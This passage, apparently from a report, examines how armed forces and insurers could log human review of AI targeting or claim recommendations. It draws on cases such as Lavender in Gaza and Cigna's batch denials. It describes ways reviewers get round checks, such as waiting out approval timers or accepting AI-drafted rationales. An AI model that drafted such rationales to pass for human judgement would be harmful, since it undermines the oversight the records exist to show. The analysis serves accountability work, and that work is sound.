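Suppose the designers add the warning "Imagery more than 12 months old" to the commander's screen. An investigator needs four entries in the records to find out how people handled that uncertainty.

| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| The doubt as stated | The analyst's original words, the date of the evidence and any rival explanation |
| The warning shown | Its exact text, the time, its place on the screen and the rule that triggered it |
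| The response | Who dismissed or accepted it, on what authority, and why |
| What followed | Any new source, delay, change of weapon or decision not to strike |

The analyst's original words matter because qualifications tend to disappear as a report moves up the chain of command. "Probably a weapons store, if nobody has moved in since last year" can reach the commander as "weapons store". If the log keeps both versions, an investigator can see who removed the condition.

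The log also needs to distinguish between rejecting the software's recommendation to strike and striking despite its warning, since people call both an override. If the log counts them together, a unit that has never rejected a target could still show a reassuring number of overrides.

The action that followed a warning is often the most revealing entry, but it has to address the doubt that was raised. Ordering a new satellite picture directly addresses the age of the old one. A delay helps only if somebody used the time to find something out, and it may have had more to do with the availability of aircraft. Choosing a smaller bomb can reduce the harm to nearby houses, but it doesn't establish whether the warehouse is a lawful target or is now, for example, a bakery. A decision not to strike is good evidence that the warning mattered if the file links the two.

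### Choice or habit

The click that dismisses a warning does not, on its own, show that a commander exercised judgement. A commander who knew that the drone crew had sighted rockets may have made a considered choice, but the system would record the same click if the commander had closed the box because it was in the way.

In an invented example, 70 per cent of commanders who exercise judgement dismiss this warning, many because they have a better source, and 95 per cent of those who merely approve also dismiss it. If the probability that a commander exercised judgement starts at 50 per cent, a dismissal lowers it only to 42 per cent (a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.95, or 0.74). Acting on the warning raises it to 86 per cent (0.30 / 0.05, or 6).

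A written reason can distinguish between the two commanders if it addresses the specific warning. The drone sighting does, because it explains why the old imagery was not an obstacle. "Operational necessity", chosen from a menu, would fit any warning about any target. "Expediency" is equally general. In a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, sources gave it as the reason commanders decided to bypass warnings of outdated intelligence before American forces struck a school in Minab, Iran.

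Habitual dismissal often starts with alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms because they receive many and few of them matter. Suppose that 60 of every 100 requests trigger the old-imagery warning, but only three of those 60 buildings have changed use. An officer who dismisses every warning will be right 57 times out of 60. Each harmless dismissal makes the next one easier, and the officer may learn nothing from the three mistakes, because nobody may ever report back that a destroyed building had become a bakery.

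An officer's past responses to these warnings can help to show whether a dismissal was a habit. An officer who weighs the warnings should, other things being equal, dismiss fewer of them when the picture is five years old than when it is 13 months old. If the officer dismisses both at the same rate, the picture's age probably plays no part in the decision.

The force could cut the number of warnings by raising the limit from 12 months to three years. Officers might then take the remaining warnings more seriously, but the 14-month-old warehouse picture would no longer trigger one.

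## Records of time pressure and workload

A commander who dismisses a warning may be acting out of habit or may have no time to do anything else. The warehouse commander had six minutes. To find out whether that was enough, an investigator needs to know what else the commander had to do in that time and who set the limit.

### What to record

The table gives the main entries, with invented values for the warehouse.

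| Entry | Warehouse request |
|---|---|
| When the recommendation arrived | 16:10:00 |
| When the commander opened it | 16:10:00 |
| When the commander decided | 16:15:30 |
| Other requests waiting | 9 |
| Commander's time on shift | 11 hours |
| Deadline and its source | 16:16:00, when the nearest aircraft had to leave to refuel |

The log should record separately when a request arrives and when the commander opens it. If a request waits in the queue for 40 minutes and then gets 30 seconds of attention, a log with only the arrival and decision times makes it look like a long deliberation. The log should also show how many requests are waiting, because a commander with nine in the queue has a reason to hurry the current one, whatever its deadline. It should also record which request is in front on the screen, since otherwise the same minute would be counted toward both requests when a commander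 has two open at once.

Records can easily omit the source of a deadline. If the enemy is loading rockets onto a lorry, nobody on the commander's side can extend the time. In the warehouse case, the building could not move, and the limit came from an aircraft's fuel. A second aircraft would have allowed another hour. An investigator can ask who had the power to move the deadline and whether anyone asked them to.

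### The capacity sum

An outsider who has no access to the logs can still estimate the time available:

minutes per target = reviewer-minutes available / number of targets

In a hypothetical example, 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift and have 1,000 targets to review between them. They have 14,400 minutes in total (20 × 12 × 60), or 14.4 minutes per target. If two people must review each target, each has 7.2 minutes for it.

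Even 7.2 minutes overstates the time available, because it assumes that staff never eat, take a phone call or hand over to the next shift. If reviewing fills 70 per cent of the shift, the figure drops to 5 minutes. Rejected targets also take time to review. Staff who reject one proposal in three must review 1,500 to reach 1,000 strikes, so a higher rejection rate leaves less time for each proposal.

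Averages also hide bursts. If 300 of the targets arrive in one hour and must be answered within that hour, with two people reviewing each target, each of the 20 reviewers has 2 minutes per target. The average also doesn't show how reviewers divided their time among targets. An average of 14.4 minutes could mean an hour each for 200 difficult targets and 3 minutes each for the other 800, which might be sensible.

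### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known review time in military targeting comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation of the Israeli campaign in Gaza for +972 Magazine and Local Call. It drew on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said that in earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill someone at home had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior militant, then find out where the person lived and when they were home. That was manageable for a few dozen names. After the attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended the policy of targeting people at home to junior militants, and the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 people.

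About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that 90 per cent had been correctly linked to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and getting through dozens a day, and described the job as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". B. used the 20 seconds to make sure that the target was a man, for instance from his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. Officers then checked how many civilian deaths were expected, but two of the officers said that the army had already set the permitted number, at up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant.

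The procedure's twenty seconds were enough to recognise a man's voice, but not to find out whether he was a militant. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else, and hearing a male voice on the line would not have revealed the mistake. A record of review time is therefore of little use unless it also states what the reviewer had to check.

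Fifty analysts on 12-hour shifts could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about a month at half an hour each, or in about eight months at four hours each, so the number of names alone does not explain the brief reviews. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Lavender and its companion system, the Gospel, could have been a useful starting point if the army had employed enough analysts to examine every recommendation. An officer quoted by Abraham defended the shortcut by saying that a junior militant did not justify the "manpower and time". That was a decision about priorities, and a proper record would name the person who made it.

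The officers also described pressure to find more targets. B. recalled superiors shouting for more, and said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. Another officer, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked targets to their homes because the number of attacks had fallen. An empty queue can evidently create as much pressure as a full one. Lowering the threshold in response can also undermine an earlier accuracy check, since little can be learned from a sample drawn at one threshold about the names added at a lower one. The log should record the threshold alongside the length of the queue.

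The Gospel marks buildings rather than people. The Israeli military said it helped to identify enemy fighters and equipment rapidly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, including over 3,500 that month, or about 270 a day. Tech Brew cites a former Israeli chief of staff's estimate that one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously. Scrutinising each target as closely as before would have taken far more staff, but the figures don't show how long anyone spent reviewing each building.

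The Israeli military rejected the Lavender account in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it is a list of people cleared for attack. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every target. It rejected outright any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

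Much of the military's account is compatible with what the officers said, because the military described its rules and the officers described their routine. The two accounts conflict on whether the military uses software to predict who is a militant. Slides that Abraham obtained from a 2023 lecture support the officers. In the lecture, an Israeli intelligence commander presented a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants.

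The evidence for the 20-second figure is weaker. The figure is one unnamed officer's estimate of his own routine, although other officers also said that the target's sex was the only check. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 shared the accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think-tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. The military's statement contained no opening and decision times, although a few thousand pairs of them would do much to settle the dispute.

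### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

According to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, software flagged treatments that did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took about 10 seconds.

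Dividing the available working time by the number of claims would have revealed this even without the 1.2-second figure. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Forty working days of eight hours contain 1,152,000 seconds, so a doctor who did nothing else would have had less than 10 seconds per claim, which is too short to read a patient's file.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many of these claims they had cleared, so the company was measuring speed. One patient, himself a physician, appealed against the refusal of a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer who read the medical record found the test necessary.

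Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. Two members sued in California, citing the 1.2-second figure, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

A better defence might have been that experts had already made the medical decision when they chose which tests suited which illnesses. But however carefully Muney's team drew up that list, it couldn't cover anything unusual about a particular patient, which is why regulators expected a doctor to look at the file.

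### Reviewing targets before a war

Armed forces can make a similar, and often stronger, argument about planned targets. After striking at least 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 Iran campaign, American forces passed 5,000 within 10 days, according to Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports a total of 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

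For the hypothetical team of 20, that pace would leave 14.4 minutes per target on the first day and about 42 minutes on an average day. Tech Brew suggests that AI reduced the number of analysts needed in Iran to about 20, but that figure may come from the Army exercises that Probasco studied, which gave the same number. Without the actual number of reviewers, this calculation cannot show how much time they had.

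It could also miss most of the work, which may have been done beforehand. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 2 March that the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning", according to the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. If planners had spent three days studying a missile base the year before, a one-minute approval on the day might be sound.

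A guest commentary from RUSI argues that forces should move human judgement to a point where people have full information and no time pressure. It contrasts the Iran campaign with Midnight Hammer, the American operation nine months earlier, whose strikes lasted less than an hour. The advice is good for fixed sites, as long as somebody checks shortly before the attack that the facts still hold. Out-of-date intelligence reportedly led to the first-day strike on a school in Minab. The record for a planned target should therefore include the date of the last full review and everything checked since.

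Targets added during a campaign have no such history. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets and turned weeks of planning into "real-time operations". According to Klare, Maven can also process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. An investigator would need to separate targets added during a campaign from the planned ones before calculating anything.

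Critics have concluded that reviewers had too little time. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, called the time for reviewing intelligence "exceedingly small" in an interview with O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses before Congress warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The critics may well be right, but a count of strikes can't establish it. The Pentagon's usage figures can't either, because they measure the software's workload rather than the reviewers'. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next, and that users once reached about 20 billion tokens (the small units of text that language models process) in a day.

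Faster software can give people more time to respond. An Air Force general credited AI with cutting the time it takes to deliver threat information to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Crews warned that much sooner have more time to respond. A targeting cell would also gain time if headquarters kept its deadlines and number of targets the same.

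### Fast experts and slow approvals

An experienced imagery analyst may recognise an ammunition store in five seconds from its blast walls and guard posts, much as a strong chess player sees a good move before working out why it is good. The analyst is still exercising judgement, because different walls would have led to a different answer. A rule that treated every ten-second decision as approval without judgement would penalise some of the best staff.

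This kind of skill comes from seeing many cases and learning how they turned out. Forces often lack that feedback, and without it an analyst may become more confident without becoming more accurate. The features that analysts rely on to judge a case also have to be on the screen and up to date.

An expert's decision times should also vary with the evidence, for example from 15 seconds when the sources agree to four minutes when they conflict. An expert who takes 20 seconds over every case probably isn't responding to the evidence, although the software may have hidden the conflicts.

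For a single decision, a very short time is much stronger evidence against judgement than a long time is for it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 2 per cent of commanders who judge a request like the warehouse one decide within 20 seconds, and that 40 per cent of those who merely approve it do. A decision that fast lowers the probability of judgement from 50 to 5 per cent (a likelihood ratio of 0.02 / 0.40, or 0.05). Suppose also that 60 per cent of those who judge take more than five minutes, and that 40 per cent of those who merely approve take that long because they are busy with something else. The warehouse commander's five and a half minutes then raise the probability from 50 to only 60 per cent (a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5).

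The first result depends heavily on the person and the task. If 30 per cent of expert analysts who judge an obvious target do so within 20 seconds, a decision that fast lowers the probability of meaningful judgement only to 43 per cent.

Timing records can rule out particular acts more firmly. In the warehouse log, the estimate of civilian harm was open for 50 seconds before the commander approved the strike. If the estimate was 600 words long, reading it at 250 words a minute would take 2.4 minutes, so the commander did not read all of it in those 50 seconds. The legal adviser may have explained it by phone, in which case the call log should show the call.

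A reviewer may spend a long time on the wrong question. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". A reviewer could spend an hour choosing the right bomb for the warehouse without questioning such an assumption.

### Minimum review times

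A force could respond by locking the approve button for, say, four minutes after a request is opened. This would stop the simplest form of the batch approvals that Cigna's doctors described. But a reviewer could open ten requests together, do something else while the timers run, and approve them all when the timers end. Logging which request is on screen would reveal this, but reviewers could get around the log by leaving each request open in turn while they talk to a colleague.

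If reviewers must wait a fixed minimum time before the approval button unlocks, and most approvals come within five seconds of it unlocking, they are probably waiting for the timer. A fixed minimum also wastes minutes on obvious cases that a reviewer could have spent on doubtful ones, and it needs an exception for troops under fire. Units in a hurry will be tempted to use that exception when they are not under fire, so the log should record who used it and why.

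Any minimum review time also has to fit within the time reviewers have. Two 10-minute reviews for each of 1,000 targets take 20,000 minutes, but the 20 reviewers have only 14,400 between them. Unless headquarters adds staff or drops targets, people will have to fake some of the reviews. Limiting the number of targets per shift, here to 720, addresses the shortage more directly and leaves reviewers free to divide their time. Staff can get around this limit too, by entering a compound of 12 buildings as one target, so it has to count every building that needs its own check.

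## The decision-maker's own reasons and dissent

A timer can give a commander four minutes with the warehouse file, but the file also needs written reasons, in the commander's own words, to record what the commander thought about in that time. These reasons can be the best evidence of judgement in the record, though they are also the easiest part to fake.

### What makes a reason worth reading

A reason is strong evidence of judgement if someone who had not thought about the case would have been unlikely to write it. A simple check is to imagine the sentence in another target's file. "Valid military objective, strike proportionate" would fit there just as well, so it is no better evidence than the signature alone. "The drone crew could only see the north door" is stronger evidence because it is specific to this case. If the commander cites a fact that was not on the screen, a phone log or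 drone report may also confirm where it came from.

A commander's written reason can be evidence of judgement even if it is wrong. Suppose the commander writes that guards at the gate suggest a building is a weapons store, but the building is a bakery and the guards are its night watchmen. The written reason still shows that the commander noticed the guards and drew a conclusion from them.

A tick box can't pass the check, because everyone who ticks it leaves the same mark. Some organisations ask for little more. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) treats a signed-off document or a closed ticket as enough to satisfy the human-review requirement for many uses of AI, and makes a log of reviews optional. A closed ticket shows who took responsibility, but not what they checked. Such a record may be reasonable for an internal memo, and Oregon asks for more detail where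 the risk is higher.

Pasted phrases are nearly as weak a form of evidence, though software can find them by searching a unit's files for repeated wording. Repetition alone doesn't prove carelessness, since 40 rocket launchers parked in open desert may justify 40 almost identical entries.

### Reasons written after the result

A reason is much less valuable if the writer already knows how the strike turned out. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues note that decision-making is vulnerable to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. If rockets explode in the burning warehouse, the commander may sincerely remember the drone sighting as decisive. The same commander may just as sincerely remember having worried about the old picture if the dead turn out to be bakers.

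Inquiries have faced the problem of unreliable later accounts before. The Vincennes tapes showed that a crew member had misremembered the airliner's altitude, but no tape could have corrected someone's false memory of why they made a decision. In the cancelled grants case, the judge trusted emails written at the time over the chairman's later testimony.

People also choose a flattering comparison when they describe their use of AI. Loi argues that scholars compare themselves with someone who accepts everything a chatbot writes, when the relevant comparison is with working unaided. An officer who tells an inquiry "I didn't just accept the recommendation" may be making the same comparison, and may sincerely believe they exercised judgement.

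This problem is fairly easy to fix. The system can lock the entry when the commander approves the strike and store anything the commander adds later as a separate note with its own timestamp.

### Reasons drafted by the AI

Specific details in a rationale do not show that the commander considered them if a language model wrote the text. If the model that recommended the strike also drafts the rationale, it can cite the drone sighting, the north door and the age of the picture, provided they are in its data. The draft may be accurate and well argued, but the model would have written the same text without the commander's involvement. By accepting it, the commander approves the recommendation a second time without giving reasons of their own.

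The commander's edits to the model's draft are better evidence. Loi's archive for the paper that AI helped to write records which AI draft went into which revision. A force could keep the same kind of record, with the model's draft, the final text and every edit between them. If the draft cites lorries arriving at night and the commander replaces that with "lorries also serve the market, ignore", the edit shows that the commander considered a piece of evidence and rejected it. A draft accepted unchanged after four seconds is no better evidence than a signature. Acceptance without changes after two minutes is ambiguous, because the commander may have read the draft carefully and agreed with it.

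A general statement that AI helped would not solve the problem. Loi notes that a phrase like "AI tools were consulted during drafting" satisfies the disclosure rules of academic journals without revealing how much the software did.

### Recording a judgement as it forms

In several designs, decision-makers explain their thinking while it can still affect the decision. The most direct of these records their first view before they see the AI's output, and their reason for any later change.

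The first view should include how confident the decision-maker is in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 puzzles on which 27 participants initially disagreed with an AI. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's. A commander who switches without citing a new fact therefore warrants more suspicion if they were nearly certain at first than if they were guessing.

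*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first view agrees with the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. This matters less for evidence of judgement if the person gave a specific reason along with that first view.

Targeting is harder because the request itself can reveal the software's assessment. The warehouse request reached the commander because software had flagged the building, so hiding the score of 0.87 would not conceal that assessment. The design suits the imagery analyst better, who can label pictures of both flagged and unflagged buildings before learning which are which.

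Commanders can say in advance what fact would change their minds, for example, "I would stop if civilians were working there." Doing so applies the counterfactual test and tells staff what to look for. The log will show whether anyone looked, and if someone reports civilians and the strike goes ahead anyway, the commander has to explain why.

Asking the commander for the strongest case against the strike tests whether they considered another explanation. The screen may not help them do so. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) observes that most systems explain only the machine's own choice, even when they make users think first. It proposes software that helps people test several hypotheses. For the warehouse, the software would show the evidence for and against the building being a food depot, as well as a weapons store.

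### Logging disagreement

Analysts and legal advisers may see problems that the commander missed. The file should record their objection in their own words, when they made it, whether the commander received it, and the reply. The captain of the Vincennes raised his hand in response to a warning about a commercial flight, which showed that he had heard the warning but not why he set it aside.

An objection on its own is evidence that the objector exercised judgement. The commander's reply is evidence about the commander's judgement, especially if it addresses the point raised. A reply such as "Noted" is weaker evidence because it could answer any objection.

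A file that records no dissent is hard to interpret. The staff may have agreed, or nobody may have asked them, or a captain may not have wanted to contradict a general. Advisers should therefore write down their view before they learn which option the commander prefers. A force could also require advisers to name the weakest point in the case for the strike, so that they can't simply enter "no objection", although some would soon start giving a stock answer.

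Disagreement with software can stay rare even when the software performs badly. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, cite figures for RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it 3.2 per cent of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. The officials had probably never seen that second figure, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether they found the ratings convincing.

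### Experiments on cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can proceed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) takes the idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, and applies it to AI advice.

In one experiment, 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or first give their own answer, which they could then revise.

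When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in the forcing designs. The share who identified the right ingredient rose from 8 per cent to 27 per cent with forcing. But participants without any AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so forcing recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Answering before seeing the suggestion did not lead to significantly better results than waiting for it.

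Agudo and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters if people judge before or after seeing an AI's assessment. They asked 150 people to judge defendants from witness statements, with an AI that was wrong about one case in three. When the AI was wrong, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing its assessment were right, against 37 per cent of those who judged afterwards. The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. After this, 43 per cent were right, not significantly more than the 34 per cent in the other group. A second experiment with 260 people found the same pattern.

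Few participants had accepted the wrong assessment outright. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did so, while 67 changed it to "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong. In a log that counted only rejections of the AI's assessment, those 67 would appear to have judged independently. If the log also included each participant's initial view, an investigator could see that some of the 67 had started with the right answer and moved partway towards the AI's.

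*Think Before You Accept* (2026) is the experiment that comes closest to testing a requirement for written reasons. Students reviewed eight AI suggestions for their writing; 64 had to justify their choices in writing and 65 only had to choose. Requiring a justification cut the odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by roughly three-quarters, with no clear effect on sound ones. Still, 10 of the 64 accepted all eight suggestions.

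Other recent results are weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts, some containing a planted error. One group identified the assumptions behind a plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt. People who identified assumptions missed fewer errors than those who answered the "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from people with no prompt. A further analysis that adjusted for participants' traits linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. Participants also chose the assumptions from lists written by a language model, so a military version would record only which assumptions people ticked.

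*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, in which partial explanations meant to make people think reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. Users in *Engaging with AI* (2025) thought more critically when the software prompted them with reflective questions, yet still tended to follow it when it was wrong. *Who Does What?* notes findings that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse.

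A design can also make people warier of all advice, good or bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person trial of a disclaimer, highlighted uncertainty, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some settings, but in general none helped people tell good advice from bad. A commander who became equally suspicious of every recommendation would reject more mistaken recommendations, but also more sound ones.

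The burden on users was moderate. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the drops in their trust and in their wish to use the system were not statistically significant. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload. Waiting thirty seconds for each of 1,000 targets would take 500 minutes of staff time.

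None of these participants was choosing a military target, and the results conflict too much to be sure that the designs would improve a commander's decisions. There is a stronger case for using the designs to create records. Agudo and colleagues could measure how much the AI had changed people's answers only because they had stored the first answer.

### Two entries for the warehouse

Both invented entries below accompany an approval at 16:15:30. The first is complete, in the sense that every box contains text.

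| Field | Entry | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Valid military target. Strike necessary and proportionate." | Nothing about this building, since the words fit any approved strike |
| What would change my mind | "New intelligence." | No particular fact that anyone could look for |
| Case against | "None." | The commander overlooked the old picture and the school across the road, or chose not to mention them |
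| Disagreement | "No objections." | Nobody objected, but perhaps nobody was asked |
| Writing log | Pasted at 16:15:27, identical to 43 earlier entries | The commander did not compose the text for this case |

The other commander typed in short bursts after a phone call.

| Field | Entry | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Picture too old to rely on. Rang analyst. Drone crew saw rockets carried in Tuesday." | The commander noticed the date, doubted the label and found a newer source, which the phone log and the crew's report can confirm |
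| What would change my mind | "Civilians working there, e.g. regular deliveries." | The commander named the right fact, but the log shows that nobody searched for deliveries |
| Case against | "Crew saw one door, once. Could be other tenants." | The commander considered a shared building but did not rule it out |
| Disagreement | "Legal wanted new picture first. Cloud until tonight. Going with drone sighting." | The objection reached the commander, who answered it, and the adviser's own note should match |
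| Writing log | Typed from 16:11:40 to 16:14:20 | The text predates the approval and accounts for much of the gap in the screen log |

The second entry is good evidence that the commander judged whether the building held weapons, but it doesn't prove that the decision was right. The software had left out the satellite picture of the bakery vans, which was what the commander said would matter. An inquiry could use the entry to criticise both the software for this omission and the commander for approving the strike without asking anyone to look for deliveries. The first commander wrote nothing of substance, so the inquiry would have much less evidence to examine.

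### The burden of writing

That difference gives officers a reason to write defensively. An officer who expects an inquiry may leave out doubts or ask a lawyer for safe wording. Loi argues from incentives, without data, that scholars have the most reason to understate AI's role in their most important work. Officers would likewise be under the most pressure to write defensively about the strikes that most need an honest record.

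Officers who write their reasons defensively may still check the evidence, for example by looking up an image's date so they can cite it. The box for the case against the decision is less likely to be filled in candidly, because few people will volunteer the best argument for prosecuting them. A force could have an analyst write that case and require the commander to answer it. It could also punish a missing answer more severely than an honest mistake, although officers would believe this only after seeing it happen.

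Writing an entry also takes time. If each one takes two minutes, the hypothetical team of 20 reviewers with 1,000 targets a day would spend 2,000 of its 14,400 minutes on entries, or 14 per cent. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, the entry alone would take longer than the 72 seconds available for each decision. An expert who recognises an ammunition store in five seconds would spend 24 times as long writing down the reasons.

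Voice notes would let decision-makers record their reasons faster. Typing 60 words at 40 words a minute takes a minute and a half, while saying them at 150 words a minute takes 24 seconds. The force should keep the audio as well as the transcript, because transcription software may turn a hesitant "probably, I think" into a plain statement. For troops under fire, recorded radio traffic may have to be enough, and a statement written that evening should show the time it was written.

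Another reply is to ask for full entries only for graver decisions, such as those with a high estimate of civilian deaths, old evidence or a dissenting adviser. This would save a lot of writing, but the software's mistakes can affect which decisions are treated as grave. If the system wrongly records that nobody works in the warehouse, it will estimate few deaths, and the decision-maker will have little to explain. Asking for full entries for a random sample of the apparently easy cases would provide some protection.

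Fluent writers may still look more thoughtful than they are, and officers working in a second language may look less thoughtful than they are. Fischer and Schraffenberger write in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that no simple method exists for assessing how far a person engaged with a machine's advice. They propose a questionnaire in which people rate their own engagement. That may work in research, where participants have little to lose, but a commander facing an inquiry would have a reason to give a high rating.

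Assessors can reduce the advantage fluent writers have by ignoring style and listing the facts they can check. The note "Rang analyst, rockets Tuesday, one door only" records a call, a sighting and a limit on what the crew saw, while three polished paragraphs about military necessity may contain no checkable facts.

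## Whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

A good written reason for a strike is evidence that the commander judged that strike. It does not show how often the commander would accept a wrong recommendation from the AI, because the recommendation for that strike may have been right. To find out, an investigator has to examine many decisions and know which of the recommendations were wrong.

Armed forces can more easily produce an override rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), cites an audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The override rate would be 5 per cent whether the officers approved almost anything the software produced, or the software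 was right 95 per cent of the time and they caught the remaining mistakes.

### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects ten, all of them wrong. Reviewer B rejects ten at random, typically nine right and one wrong. Both override 1 per cent of the recommendations, but only A can distinguish the wrong ones from the right ones. Reviewer C rejects 120, of which 80 are wrong. A headquarters that looked only at override rates might think C was being obstructive, even though C caught far more errors than A or B.

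| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 10 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 0 of 900 | 9 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Criterion (c) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

The last two rows come from signal-detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to give one answer or the other:

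d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of sound ones. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. For C, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.70), or about 2.5. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell right from wrong, and 3 is close to perfect. A high c means that the reviewer is reluctant to reject anything. (A's false-rejection rate of zero would make d′ infinite, so the table uses a standard correction that adds half a case to each of A's counts and one to each total.)

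Reviewer A has nearly as much ability as Reviewer C but lets 90 wrong recommendations through, because A rejects only the most obvious mistakes. Telling A to reject more readily could prevent a lot of harm. The same instruction would make Reviewer B reject more of the sound recommendations as well as more of the wrong ones, so B would need better information or training instead.

These measures don't show whether the AI changed the reviewer's mind. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, a tester needs the reviewer's first answer, the AI's advice, the reviewer's final answer and the correct answer. The tester calculates how often reviewers who started with the right answer kept it when the AI was wrong, and how often reviewers who started with the wrong answer switched when the AI was right. A reviewer who never changes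 an answer scores 100 per cent on keeping right answers and zero on correcting wrong ones.

### Experiments up to 2024

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people give up their own view in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol marking each as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot that had told them it could make mistakes then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

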